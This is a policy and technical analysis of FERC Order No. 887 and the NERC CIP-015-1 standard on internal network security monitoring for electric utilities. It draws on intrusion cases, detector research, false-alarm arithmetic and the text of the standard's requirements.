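A utility that assumed breach would still want to monitor inside every segment that held more than one machine. Forrester advised organizations to inspect and log all traffic going into and out of each "microperimeter". If they did only that, an intruder could move unseen between two machines in the same segment. Small perimeters limit how far such an intruder can go, but they can leave internal traffic unmonitored, as the large perimeter they replaced did.

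## The case that a guarded perimeter leaves a gap

On January 20, 2022, FERC proposed that utilities should have to monitor the traffic inside their perimeters. Its argument had four steps:

- intruders sometimes get past a perimeter, even one that a utility guards well
- once inside, they have to use the network to reach other machines
- the CIP standards do not require anyone to monitor that part of the network
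- a utility that detects an intruder earlier suffers less harm

FERC received 22 sets of comments and kept this argument in Order No. 887, which it issued on January 19, 2023. No commenter completely opposed internal monitoring for high impact systems, and NERC supported it. Consumers, a utility, had already installed it for most of its high and medium impact systems. The commenters disagreed mainly about which other systems to include and whether the money would be better spent elsewhere.

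### FERC's reasoning

FERC described two main routes past a perimeter: a tampered update from a trusted supplier, and an employee who misuses administrator rights. Perimeter controls would stop neither, because they let in trusted software and people.

The argument for internal monitoring is strongest for intruders who move from one machine to another, because they have to send messages in a protocol that the second machine accepts, and a well-placed sensor can record those messages. But FERC also expected monitoring to make it harder for an attacker to gain administrator rights or run unauthorized code, and both can happen on a single machine without producing any network traffic. An employee who deletes logs, another of FERC's examples, may not need the network either.

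Few disputed that the existing rules left a gap. NERC agreed that they covered malicious traffic at the access points but not necessarily the activity of people who already had access. At a FERC conference in September 2021, a speaker from Dragos, a company that sells monitoring for industrial networks, estimated that about 70 percent of the CIP standards dealt with prevention. NERC had published guidance that year on how to put sensors inside a perimeter without breaking other CIP rules, but utilities did not have to install any.

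FERC reasoned that an undetected attacker has time to compromise more devices, steal passwords and map the network. Removing the attacker at that stage can take months or years. In the worst case, the attacker could reach the system that controls circuit breakers and disconnect power plants or customers. Recorded traffic can also show when the intrusion began, and therefore which backups are safe to restore.

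### The three security objectives

Order No. 887 required NERC's new standard to address three objectives:

1. Utilities should develop baselines of the traffic inside what FERC called the CIP-networked environment.
2. They should monitor for and detect unauthorized activity, connections, devices and software there.
3. They should be able to identify unusual activity "to a high level of confidence". To do this, they should log network traffic, keep the logs and other data they collect, and make it harder for attackers to remove evidence from the devices they compromise.

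The third objective addresses a weakness of device logs. An intruder who controls the data server may be able to erase its log, but would have to break into another machine to erase a record of the server's traffic stored there.

FERC softened this objective between the proposal and the order. The proposal called for packet capture, which copies the messages themselves, whereas a simpler log might show only which machines communicated and when. Order No. 887 mentions packet capture only as one way to log traffic.

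Electricity Canada, an industry association, suggested two changes that FERC did not adopt. It wanted to avoid language that favored baselines over other ways of analyzing traffic, and to replace unauthorized "software" with unauthorized "network communication protocols". The second suggestion had some merit, because a network sensor can detect which protocols a machine uses, but analysts can only infer from the traffic which programs are running on it.

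### The Ukrainian outages

FERC cited attacks on Ukraine's grid as evidence that an intruder inside a perimeter can do whatever an authorized user can. In December 2015, attackers remotely opened breakers at three Ukrainian distribution companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. They had entered the companies' office networks through malicious email attachments at least six months earlier, then stolen logins and used them to reach the control networks.

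A year later, malware called Industroyer caused a blackout in Kyiv. Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing Grid Communications Infrastructure* (2025) explains that the malware sent commands directly to a substation's controls to open breakers, using protocols with weak security. It is less clear how long the attackers had been inside before this outage.

The Ukrainian companies were not subject to CIP rules. US counterparts of the 2015 victims might not be either, because section 215 excludes local distribution. The 2016 target was a transmission substation, a kind of site that CIP rules can cover.

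In 2015, internal monitoring could plausibly have shown someone exploring the control network and, later, remote sessions on operators' workstations. In 2016, it could have shown a machine contacting breaker controls it did not normally contact. A breaker opens almost immediately, so an alert about the final commands would have come too late. Monitoring would have helped only if staff had noticed the preparations and acted on them.

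Attackers tried again in 2022 with an updated version of Industroyer, and Idaho National Laboratory reports that defenders foiled the attempt before it caused a blackout. Defenders can therefore still stop attackers who are ready to strike, though this one case does not show how much internal monitoring would add.

### SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that organizations use to monitor and manage their networks. Attackers whom the US government linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in Orion updates, which carried a genuine SolarWinds certificate. Customers began installing the updates in spring 2020, and the security firm FireEye discovered the campaign on December 13, so the code could have been in a customer's network for about nine months.

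CyberScoop's *Hundreds of electric utilities downloaded SolarWinds backdoor, regulator says* reported that about a quarter of the roughly 1,500 utilities in a NERC survey had installed the malicious software, a minority of them on their control networks. The "overwhelming majority" saw no sign that the attackers had communicated with it.

Outside experts were less reassured, and one told Utility Dive that it was too early to rule out further activity because the attackers might have left other ways in. Staff from FERC and NERC's information-sharing center later reported signs of the compromise even on networks that did not use Orion, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

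Many of these utilities had to follow CIP rules, but NERC's totals do not show how many of the affected control networks were high or medium impact. The survey is good evidence that hostile code can get into utilities through a trusted supplier, but weaker evidence that the attackers could have done much once inside. FERC wrote that the attack had bypassed all the perimeter controls that normally reveal an attack's early phases. The code's delivery did bypass them, but the code still had to contact its operators across the boundary, and a deny-by-default firewall could have blocked that contact. The attackers may also have been more interested in government agencies.

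Internal monitoring might have had trouble with Orion in particular. Orion is designed to contact other machines, so much of that traffic would have been normal by the baseline. Logins from the Orion server to machines it usually only checked on would have been a better clue.

FERC's other example was Colonial Pipeline, a fuel pipeline company that is outside the CIP rules. In May 2021, criminals got in through an old remote-access profile that the company no longer meant to use. They attacked its office systems with ransomware, and Colonial shut down the pipeline as a precaution. FERC suggested that internal monitoring could make such a shutdown unnecessary. This is plausible, because managers might have kept the pipeline running if they could see that the attackers had not reached the control systems, though they would have needed a lot of confidence in their sensors.

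### Volt Typhoon in Littleton

Volt Typhoon is a Chinese state-sponsored group that has broken into critical infrastructure in Guam and the US mainland. US agencies believe it is preparing to disrupt services in a future crisis or conflict, though China denies involvement. Bamber and Shelley (2026), in *Major Cyber Incident*, date the campaign from mid-2021. But federal agencies found in February 2024 that the group had kept access to some victims' office networks for at least five years, which would mean it first broke in by early 2019.

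One victim was the municipal electric and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, which serves two towns northwest of Boston. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the intruders got in through a firewall that had missed a critical security update. They took maps of the local grid, login details for substations, and documents about the control system. They also compromised servers that managed the virtual machines behind grid equipment.

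The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility’s systems for 10 months* reports that the intrusion began in February 2023. The utility learned of it that November, when the FBI called. The American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, reports that the general manager, Nick Lawler, suspected a scam because the caller wanted him to click on a link. He believed the caller only after federal agents came to his office the following Monday and he saw records of the intruders' activity.

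The records came from sensors that Littleton had begun installing on its control network, with federal funding, a month or two before the call. Dragos, which supplied the sensors, reports that the records confirmed the intruders had moved between machines close to the control systems. They had used a Windows file-sharing protocol and a remote desktop protocol, which lets someone operate one computer from another.

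Littleton is the best-documented US case of the problem FERC described, but it only partly supports FERC's remedy. The sensors helped the utility trace where the intruders had been, but the first warning came from the FBI. The utility had not finished setting up the monitoring service, so the case is not a fair test of whether a mature system would have detected the intrusion. If sensors had been running in February, they could plausibly have recorded the same movements months earlier. Dragos has a commercial interest in how people see the case.

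Littleton was not subject to CIP rules, because it owns no generation and is not part of the bulk electric system. The new monitoring standards would not cover it either.

Accounts differ on how well its network was divided. The American Public Power Association describes a flat network, in which anyone with administrator credentials could reach everything, and Dragos found office and control traffic on the same network. But MITRE's *Dark Reading*, a summary of a magazine article about the case, says segmentation kept the intruders from compromising the control network. The accounts may describe different parts of the system. None of them reports that the intruders operated any grid equipment.

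The benefit of earlier detection in Littleton depends on what the intruders wanted. If they wanted maps and passwords, the utility needed to catch them within days or weeks, and November was too late. If they were waiting for a conflict, detection at any time before it began would have helped. After the intrusion was detected, federal officials left the intruders in place for about another month to study their methods. Littleton then rebuilt its network from scratch, with its key parts isolated from each other.

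### Intruders in US utilities since 2025

Reports from 2025 and 2026 suggest that Littleton was not unusual. Idaho National Laboratory found that Volt Typhoon had copied databases of usernames and scrambled passwords at several US utilities. The group then moved to systems that manage substation communications and control center operations.

In its report on 2025, Dragos (2026) says that a group it calls SYLVANITE breaks in by exploiting software vulnerabilities and hands the access to VOLTZITE, its name for a group that overlaps with Volt Typhoon. SecurityBrief US reports that Dragos encountered SYLVANITE while responding to incidents at US electric and water utilities. Dragos (2026) also counted 49 percent more ransomware groups with reach into industrial networks.

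Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* reports that several state-aligned groups spent 2025 learning how industrial processes work. They looked for engineers' workstations and copied configuration and alarm files. Internal monitoring is well suited to detecting this activity, because an intruder usually has to fetch these files over the network, and a machine that has never requested them before would stand out.

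In August 2026, federal authorities disrupted another China-backed hacking operation. Jones (2026), in *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*, cites court records that list power companies among the targets of a years-long campaign.

Two months later, researchers described a network of hijacked devices that Volt Typhoon had built after an earlier US crackdown. The group had used it to infiltrate hundreds of critical infrastructure networks, according to *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026). The operation had lasted three years, and *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who said it had affected utilities. The group changed devices rapidly, which makes it harder for a firewall to keep it out by blocking known addresses.

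These findings leave little doubt that foreign groups get into US utilities and stay there. It is less clear whether the intruders were inside perimeters that the CIP rules protect. Idaho National Laboratory's finding about control center systems comes closest to showing that they were, but it does not name the utilities or give the systems' impact ratings. An intruder in a utility's office network still has to cross another boundary to reach a well-separated control center.

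Utilities may also be unable to make good use of an early warning. SANS, a security training organization, warns that companies may detect an intruder and still have no plan for responding in an industrial environment. Control center staff cannot simply disconnect a suspicious server if they need it to operate the grid.

### ITC's case for prevention

ITC, a company that owns transmission lines, made the most detailed objection. It argued that stopping intruders at the perimeter was still the most effective way to improve security, and that monitoring could congest networks and slow operators down. It wanted FERC to limit the requirement to control centers, which have more outside connections.

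Two incidents support ITC's emphasis on prevention. Littleton's intruders got in through a firewall that was missing an update. In 2019, an attacker used a known flaw to make firewalls at sPower, an independent power producer, restart repeatedly for 12 hours. The company struggled to monitor and dispatch its power plants, although they kept running. Idaho National Laboratory calls this the first cyberattack to affect US grid operations. An update could have prevented it, and internal monitoring would have done little about it.

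But updates cannot fix flaws that nobody has disclosed. Idaho National Laboratory also describes two waves of attacks on Danish utilities' firewalls in 2023. The first exploited a known flaw and compromised at least 11 companies. The second, about two weeks later, used flaws that had not been made public. SolarWinds is an even harder case for prevention, because customers let the attackers in by installing the latest update. ITC may have been right about what a utility should do first, but prevention alone is not enough.

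ITC also said that its network, like those of many other utilities, had many small perimeters in a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement rather than one large perimeter. Each small perimeter contained a few devices with few connections between them. ITC argued that monitoring such "fixed, small-scale network traffic" would cost more than it was worth.

FERC replied that monitoring works with any network layout, that nobody was required to monitor traffic inside the small perimeters, and that ITC had not explained why the benefit would be small. The reply showed that ITC's layout left a gap, but it did not show that closing the gap was worth the cost, and FERC gave no estimate of its own.

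ITC's argument is fairly good when an intruder moves between sites, because anyone going from a substation to the control center has to cross an access point where the utility already inspects traffic. It is weaker for an attack within one site. If a contractor connected an infected laptop to a substation's network, the laptop could contact every breaker controller there without crossing a boundary. The 2016 attack in Ukraine needed only one substation. Simple, repetitive traffic is also the easiest to monitor, because almost any new connection is suspicious. The main cost would be equipment at many sites.

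As an alternative, ITC recommended application allowlisting, in which a computer runs only approved programs. ITC said this offered comparable security. FERC answered that allowlisting protects individual devices and does not monitor traffic, so allowlisting and monitoring are separate layers of defense. That distinction is correct, but it does not refute ITC's claim that the two are similarly effective.

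Allowlisting is a useful control, but it is weakest against the intruders who have caused US utilities the most trouble in recent years. The Record notes that Volt Typhoon uses tools already present on its victims' networks, so many of the programs it runs would be on an approved list. A utility that used Orion would probably have approved its signed updates too. Allowlisting on the right machine might well have blocked Industroyer, which was custom malware.

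FERC did not settle whether monitoring would congest networks. It considered this a technical matter for NERC's drafting team or for utilities when they installed the equipment. That was reasonable, since utilities can often monitor a copy of the traffic without slowing the original.

### The effect on segmentation

The NAGF, a forum for companies that own power plants, supported the proposal and agreed that internal monitoring would improve security. But it warned that a complex and costly requirement could discourage utilities from dividing their networks into segments. A coalition of trade associations also pointed out that some utilities had already divided theirs, so one approach might not fit every network.

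Suppose a utility monitors a network of 20 machines with a single sensor. If it splits the network into five segments, it may need five sensors and five baselines. Monitoring costs rise as the utility further limits an intruder's movements, so it might leave the network as it is.

That would be a bad result, because segmentation can stop an intruder, while monitoring only makes the intruder easier to find. Littleton separated the parts of its network when it rebuilt, and by one account segmentation had already protected its control systems.

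FERC called this "a specific technical concern" and left it to NERC's drafting team. The team was better placed to decide where sensors should go, and FERC's objectives were broad enough to let a utility monitor small, low-risk segments more lightly. But the concern was also about incentives, which are as much FERC's responsibility as NERC's. FERC could have told NERC to ensure that utilities would not face a heavier burden for dividing their networks, but Order No. 887 contains no such instruction.

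## How internal monitoring detects an intruder, and when it fails

NERC describes internal monitoring as three stages: collection, detection and analysis. In practice, a utility copies traffic, decodes it into readable events, compares those events with known attacks and with normal behavior, and has a person investigate whatever stands out.

### Copying the traffic

Utilities mostly copy network traffic with a mirror port or a tap. A mirror port on a network switch duplicates the traffic passing through the switch's other ports. A tap is a small device on a cable that copies everything the cable carries. Ampere Industrial Security's *CIP-015* expects utilities to combine packet capture with simpler logs called flow records, which need far less storage but do not contain the commands sent over the network.

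Both methods are passive, meaning the sensor sends nothing to the machines it monitors. Operators of control networks favor this because delays matter so much. In modern substations, protective devices use a protocol called GOOSE to exchange urgent messages, such as an order to trip a breaker. According to *Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks* (Moore, 2026), these messages must arrive within about 4 milliseconds.

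A detector that sits in the path of the traffic delays it. *A multi-layered embedded intrusion detection framework for programmable logic controllers* (2025) describes one that added a median delay of 2.031 milliseconds. This did not measurably affect the controller in the study, but it would take up about half the time allowed for a GOOSE message.

Another alternative is polling, in which the monitoring system regularly requests each device's status. Wagner, Bader and colleagues (2025) chose passive copying instead for *Sherlock*, their simulation of power grid networks under attack. They point out that polling uses a lot of bandwidth and exposes the detection system to manipulated data.

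Equipment that passively copies network traffic is hard to install at some sites. Black & Veatch's *CIP-015 Compliance Guide* warns that utilities may have to replace old switches without mirror ports, that fiber-optic cables can be difficult to tap, and that installation will probably require downtime.

### Placing sensors and decoding messages

In the example network, traffic between the operator workstation and the data server never reaches the firewall, so the utility needs a sensor on the switch that connects them and another on the switch inside the substation. The monitoring standard leaves these choices to the utility. *Internal Network Security Monitoring*, a presentation by Texas RE, one of the regional bodies that audit utilities, advises collecting broadly at first and then narrowing to the most relevant data.

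If a utility can afford only a few sensors, the control center is a good place to start, because most measurements arrive there and most commands leave from there. But Wagner and colleagues warn that a sensor there misses some communications, and that an attacker in the right position could manipulate the data at any one point, so they recommend placing sensors at several points.

The sensor then has to decode what it receives. Grid equipment uses specialized protocols, such as DNP3 and IEC 104, in which a message might refer to a breaker only by a number. Software that cannot decode the protocol can record that the data server contacted the substation, but not whether it requested a voltage reading or sent a command to open a breaker. In the *Sherlock* simulation, software decoded each message, matched the numbers to readable names and updated a picture of the grid's state every second.

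### Signatures and baselines

Monitoring software looks for intruders in two main ways. It can compare traffic with signatures, which are patterns from known attacks, such as a sequence of bytes found in malware. Or it can compare traffic with a baseline of normal activity and flag anything unusual. According to *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026), signatures are precise for known attacks but fail against new ones, while baselines can reveal new attacks but cause more false alarms.

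A baseline can describe several aspects of normal traffic:

- which machines communicate, and which of them starts the connection
- which protocols and commands they use
- how often messages arrive
- what range of values the measurements fall in

*Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) describes a very simple detection method. The software records the highest and lowest value of each measurement during normal operation, adds a margin, and raises an alarm when a later value falls outside that range. A wider margin reduces false alarms but lets more attacks go undetected. More complicated detectors have the same problem, because somebody has to decide how unusual an event must be to trigger an alert.

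Baselines suit control networks because their traffic is very regular. *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS* (Lenz, Raab and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated industrial network in which messages on one wired link arrived every 46 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.37 milliseconds. When a wireless link under heavy interference replaced the cable, the average interval hardly changed, but the standard deviation rose to about 1.5 milliseconds. A detector that relied on timing could mistake the interference for an attack.

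Lenz and colleagues also cite research suggesting that industrial networks are less predictable than people often assume. On the grid, electrical measurements are probably less predictable than which machines communicate with each other. Measurements change when operators reroute power for maintenance or when the weather affects demand, but neither normally causes the operator workstation to contact a machine it has never contacted before.

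An alert is only a reason to investigate. If the software reports that the workstation has opened a remote desktop session on the data server, an analyst might check whether anyone had scheduled maintenance, compare the alert with the server's own log, and call the operator on duty. If nobody can explain the session, the analyst escalates it to the people who handle security incidents.

### Following an intruder to the substation

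In the earlier example, an attacker controls the operator workstation through a malicious update and wants to open breakers at the substation. The utility has a sensor on the control center's switch, another on the substation's switch, and the intrusion detection system that version 5 already requires at the control center's access point.

| Intruder's step | Control center sensor | Detection at the access point | Substation sensor |
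|---|---|---|---|
| The workstation tries to reach many addresses in the control center | Many short connections from one machine, most of them unsuccessful | Nothing | Nothing |
| The intruder logs in to the data server with a stolen password | A remote desktop session between two machines that do not normally use one | Nothing | Nothing |
| The intruder uses the data server to log in to a substation device | A login session from a server that normally sends only measurement requests and commands | The same session, if the firewall permits it | The same session, arriving from a familiar address |
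| The substation device sends false messages to the breaker controllers | Nothing | Nothing | Breaker messages from an unusual source or with the wrong numbering |

The first two steps give the utility its best chance, because the traffic is unusual and the intruder cannot yet operate any equipment.

The final step never reaches the control center if the device uses GOOSE, since these messages stay on the local network. GOOSE has no built-in way to verify who sent a message, but each message carries two counters. One goes up when the equipment changes state, and the other when the device repeats a message. If an attacker records a message and sends it again later, its counters will usually be wrong.

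*An Advanced Cyber-Physical System Security Testbed for Substation Automation* (2025) describes a laboratory test in which researchers replayed a recorded message, and a breaker controller issued a trip signal even though the current was normal. Their sensor detected the mismatched counters in under half a millisecond, but it could not have detected a false message with the correct numbering and timing.

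The intruder could also skip the last two steps and send an ordinary command from the data server, which would look normal to all three systems. A less careful intruder might send the command straight from the workstation. *Reliability Standard CIP-015-1 and the Internal Network Security Monitoring (INSM) Journey*, from MRO, another regional body, suggests looking for this kind of activity, in which a machine sends DNP3 traffic to field equipment without having been set up to do so.

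### Why most alerts are false

Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose a utility's network carries 200,000 connections a day and 20 of them are malicious. A detector that flags 90 percent of the malicious connections and 0.1 percent of the normal ones would raise about 18 correct alarms and 200 false ones each day.

- Real alerts: 90 percent of 20 is 18.
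- False alerts: 0.1 percent of 199,980 is about 200.
- Share of alerts that are real: 18 out of 218, or about 8 percent.

A detector's false-alarm rate is the share of normal connections that it flags as malicious. Normal connections outnumber malicious ones 10,000 to 1, so a rate of 0.1 percent produces about ten false alarms for every malicious connection. Inferring from that rate that 99.9 percent of alerts are real is known as the base-rate fallacy.

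If an analyst needs ten minutes for each alert, 218 alerts take about 36 hours, more than four people can do in a normal working day. On most days there is no intruder, so the analysts find nothing.

A better detection rate would hardly raise the share of alerts that are real. If the detector flagged 99 percent of malicious connections, that share would be about 9 percent. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 percent would raise it to almost half. A predictable network therefore helps defenders a great deal, because normal traffic sets off fewer false alarms.

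The example makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. All 18 real alerts might come from one workstation within an hour, and software that groups alerts by machine could present them as a single case. The analyst can find the intruder without catching every malicious connection. False alarms often come in groups too, for example when a new backup program starts contacting every server.

The number of false alarms also depends on how often the detector makes a decision. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) considers a detector that judges the state of an industrial plant every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day. At a 0.1 percent false-alarm rate, it would raise about three false alarms a day, which one person could handle. But a utility with such a detector at each of 50 substations would get more than 140 a day.

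Published results can hide this problem because researchers usually test detectors on data with many attacks. In the test of Moore's most accurate detector, about 7 percent of the messages were attacks, and 94 percent of the detector's alerts were real. These results imply a false-alarm rate of about 0.43 percent. With the same detection and false-alarm rates on the example network, the detector would raise about 860 false alarms a day, and only about 2 percent of its alerts would be real.

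### The CISA red-team exercise

In 2022 a large critical infrastructure organization asked the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to test its defenses. A red team (a group that imitates attackers with the owner's permission) spent three months on the test. CISA (2023) published the results in advisory AA23-059A.

The organization had a strong perimeter. The team searched more than three million internet addresses and found no service it could easily exploit, so it sent employees phishing emails. Once inside, it moved between several sites and reached workstations connected to the organization's most sensitive business systems. A multifactor authentication prompt kept it out of one of those systems, and it ran out of time to reach another.

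The team then tried to get caught by staging 13 events that should have provoked a response, but ten drew no reported reaction. Those ten included scanning the internal network, creating new administrator accounts, moving from a workstation to the server that controls logins, and sending a gigabyte of fake sensitive data to an outside system.

Three events did draw a response. The organization isolated a computer that was collecting information about user accounts, antivirus software removed a well-known malicious file, and four employees reported a simulated ransomware attack. Only the first of these could have been a success for network monitoring.

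The organization already had intrusion detection systems, and CISA considered its security mature, so the exercise is good evidence that having monitoring tools is not enough. CISA's first recommendation was to establish a baseline of normal network activity and tune the tools to detect deviations. But it also advised defenders to focus on who is accessing what, from where and when, "rather than just network traffic".

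The team attacked the business network of only one organization. A control network is usually smaller and more regular, so the same scan would probably stand out more there, if someone was checking the alerts.

### How well detectors perform in tests

Most research on industrial detectors uses simulations or small laboratory plants, because researchers don't want to attack a working grid to collect data. Many studies also test detectors that monitor physical measurements rather than connections between machines. This research is therefore only indirect evidence of how well a utility would detect an intruder who is still exploring the network.

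The *Sherlock* simulation is the closest to a power grid. Wagner and colleagues tried five existing detectors, which decode measurements from network traffic and look for abnormal behavior in the grid. Two raised a continuous alarm for most of the test. The best of the others detected 16 of 18 attacks and raised 33 false alarms in 12 hours of traffic, which represented a week of grid operation. Legitimate events, such as maintenance and switching, caused all 33 false alarms.

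The researchers got these results only after removing the measurements that switching and maintenance had changed most, which a real utility could not do. The best detector also took an average of 81 seconds to raise an alarm. That might be fast enough to catch an attacker who manipulates readings gradually, but it is too slow to stop someone from opening a breaker.

Moore trained five detectors on GOOSE messages from one simulated substation and tested them on messages from a different laboratory. He measured them with the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alerts that are real, and is 1 for a perfect detector. The detector trained on labeled attacks fell from 0.95 to 0.14. Two trained only on normal message sequences fell from about 0.87 to 0.26. The comparison exaggerates the drop because the second laboratory had not recorded some of the information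 that certain detectors used, and Moore filled the gaps with zeros. He expects that adjusting the detectors to local traffic would recover much of the lost performance.

Utilities also have trouble getting labeled examples of attacks. Wolsing and colleagues studied a detector that caught 98.7 percent of attack messages in data from a miniature gas pipeline after training on about 48,000 attack examples. With 5,000 examples, it caught about 44 percent. No utility is likely to have even 5,000 examples from its own network, so utilities have to rely mainly on a baseline of normal traffic.

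Blakely's study is more realistic in one respect, since half of its data came from a working test facility that circulates liquid sodium. He added artificial disturbances to recorded measurements and compared 11 detectors there and on a simulated chemical plant, allowing each a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. The results at the real facility were mixed:

- On seven of the nine disturbances, the best traditional statistical method flagged essentially every altered reading.
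- On a disturbance that made flow readings oscillate, the best method flagged 100 percent of altered readings in the simulation but only 6 percent at the real facility.
- Neither of the two neural networks flagged more than 12 percent of the altered readings for any disturbance.
- When old readings replaced live ones, every method failed, both in the simulation and at the real facility.

The last result is worrying because an attacker could replay normal readings to hide what the equipment is doing. A sensor that monitors connections might still detect the attacker's access to the device that sends the readings, so a utility has good reason not to rely on measurements alone.

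Detectors that analyze logs from individual computers have had similar problems outside the laboratory. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (2026) tested them in a real-world setting and found that they transferred poorly between machines, missed real attacks and raised many false alarms as normal activity changed.

Overall, these studies support simple, locally adjusted detectors rather than complicated ones. They do not show what share of intruders a utility with internal monitoring would catch, or how quickly.

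### Legitimate tools, hidden traffic and missing sensors

An intruder who uses the same tools as the staff is hard to distinguish from them. CISA's team took over workstations through the organization's own device-management system, which is normally used to install software on them. Engineers on a control network may use remote desktop sessions during maintenance, so the baseline has to allow those sessions. An intruder who used an engineer's account from the engineer's computer during working hours might never trigger an alert.

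If a utility encrypts its internal traffic, a sensor can still detect a new connection between two machines, but not a dangerous command on a connection they use every day.

A serial line is a bigger problem because its traffic does not pass through a network switch. NERC says current monitoring products work mainly with internet protocol and Ethernet networks, and it considers attacks over other kinds of links less likely. If the example utility controlled its substation over a serial line, its sensors could record the intruder breaking into the data server but not the command that followed.

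Gaps in coverage have the same effect. Without a sensor in the substation, the utility would have no record of the false breaker messages. It would also miss a new device plugged in there. Such a device usually has to request other machines' addresses over the local network before it can contact them, and only a local sensor receives those requests.

### Alert fatigue

Analysts who see hundreds of false alarms tend to start dismissing alerts without investigating them. NERC acknowledges that the electric industry is short of people who can do this work, and a small utility may have nobody on duty at night.

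Staff usually reduce false alarms by tuning the software to ignore events they have found to be harmless. Texas RE recommends continual tuning, but each exception can also hide an attack. Wagner and colleagues suggest that detectors might perform better if they had the planned maintenance schedule, which would have helped with the false alarms in their simulation. But an attacker who stole the schedule could then wait for a maintenance window.

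AI might eventually take over some of the analyst's work. Lenz and colleagues tested a large language model as a detector on data from a laboratory water-treatment plant. It raised almost constant alarms on most parts of the process, and they could not tell why it raised any particular alarm. Their computer could not run the model on the whole plant at once, so the experiment shows little about what stronger models could do.

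### A baseline that includes the intruder

If an intruder is already present when the software learns what is normal, the intruder's traffic becomes part of the baseline. This is a realistic risk for utilities installing their first sensors. In Littleton, the intruders had been in the network for months before the utility began installing sensors.

Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, trained 11 detectors on normal measurements from a laboratory water-treatment plant, then added attack data to the training set as if it were normal. Adding just 1 percent cut the F1 scores of four detectors from 0.85–0.88 to 0.30–0.44. All four had been among the five best when trained on clean data.

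Three of the four compare a new measurement with the most similar ones in the training data. If the training data contains an attack, a later attack of the same kind has a close match and looks normal. Detectors that summarize the data as a whole were much more robust but less accurate to begin with. Even when trained on clean data, the most robust detector missed about 42 percent of attack measurements.

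Each detector's alarm threshold was set using clean data with labeled attacks, which a utility would not have, so a real detector might do worse. But an intruder's share of the traffic may be far below 1 percent, as in the base-rate example, where it is 0.01 percent. This would help a statistical detector, but not a simple list of permitted connections. If the software adds every connection it observes during the learning period to the list, a single remote desktop session would make all later ones look normal.

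A utility could try to clean the data before training a detector on it. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that finds and removes suspicious records without needing to know how many there are. It improved F1 scores by an average of 11.2 percent across eight detectors and ten datasets. The method works because contaminated records tend to be unlike the rest, so it might miss malicious code that has contacted the same server every ten minutes for months. It could also delete rare but legitimate events, such as emergency switching, and the detector might then raise a false alarm during the next emergency.

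Control networks allow a more direct check, because engineers know what most of the machines are for. Before accepting a baseline, they can compare it with the network's design and ask for an explanation of each connection missing from the design. Under MRO's advice about DNP3, engineers likewise check whether anyone set up the machine to send such commands, rather than whether it has sent them before. The check is practical for a substation with a few dozen regular connections, but it takes much longer in a large control center, and it requires accurate records of the utility's network.

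## What the monitoring standard requires and what an auditor can check

How well internal monitoring works depends on where a utility puts its sensors, how it tunes them and who looks at the alerts. *CIP-015-1*, which NERC's board approved in May 2024, leaves most of those decisions to the utility. Its three requirements, R1 to R3, fill less than two pages, including the examples of evidence.

### The three requirements

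R1 requires a utility to write down and implement one or more processes for monitoring the networks inside its covered perimeters. The processes must "provide methods for detecting and evaluating anomalous network activity". Under R1's three parts, the utility must choose data feeds (the points where it copies traffic, such as a mirror port), have a method for detecting anomalous activity in those feeds, and have a method for evaluating what it detects.

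R2 requires a utility to retain monitoring data about activity it has determined to be anomalous, at least until it has finished acting on the anomaly. R3 requires the utility to protect the monitoring data it collects and retains against unauthorized deletion or modification.

| Requirement | What the utility must do | Examples of evidence | Risk factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, Part 1.1 | Implement data feeds, using a risk-based rationale | A document that explains how it chose the feeds | Medium |
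| R1, Part 1.2 | Detect anomalous activity in those feeds | Records of detections, system settings, a baseline, or documents on another method | Medium |
| R1, Part 1.3 | Evaluate the activity and decide on further action | A description of the method, records of responses, or an escalation procedure | Medium |
| R2 | Retain data about anomalous activity | A retention procedure, system settings, or reports showing how long it kept data | Lower |
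| R3 | Protect the data | Documents showing how it prevents unauthorized changes | Lower |

Under CIP-015-1, a utility that fails to implement one of the three parts of R1 commits a "high" severity violation, and a utility that includes none of them commits a "severe" violation. Any violation of R2 or R3 is severe. The standard has no "lower" or "moderate" levels, and neither of the levels it uses describes a utility that does the required work badly. A utility with one badly placed sensor has a data feed, so it fits neither level unless an auditor decides that such a feed doesn't count.

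### From FERC's objectives to NERC's text

FERC's first objective in Order No. 887 was a baseline of normal traffic, although Electricity Canada had asked it not to favor that method. The coalition of trade associations argued that baselining could mean anything from separating real alerts from false ones to mapping every packet between every pair of machines. A broader definition would cost more to meet, so the coalition wanted a forum to agree on what the term meant. FERC declined to hold the forum, kept the word "baseline", and left the details to NERC's drafting process.

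The drafting team's first text, which it posted in December 2023 as an addition to CIP-007, required a "network communications baseline". The term could be confused with the device baselines in CIP-010, but the team had not found a better one. After reading the comments, it moved "baseline" out of the requirement and into the examples of evidence. In the February edition of NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2024), the team explained that the change would also avoid limiting future technologies. A utility can therefore comply without a baseline if it documents another method, much as Electricity Canada had wanted.

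This may make little practical difference. R1 still requires utilities to detect "anomalous" activity, which the team, relying on Merriam-Webster, defined as activity that deviates from what is usual, normal or expected. Deviations are hard to find without some record of what is normal.

One possible exception is that the standard's final text does not clearly prevent utilities from relying only on signatures of known attacks. Part 1.2 requires only "one or more" detection methods, and an April 2024 draft of NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2024), an explanatory document that does not bind utilities, includes such signatures among the methods. The drafting team had written earlier that it did not intend utilities to use signatures alone.

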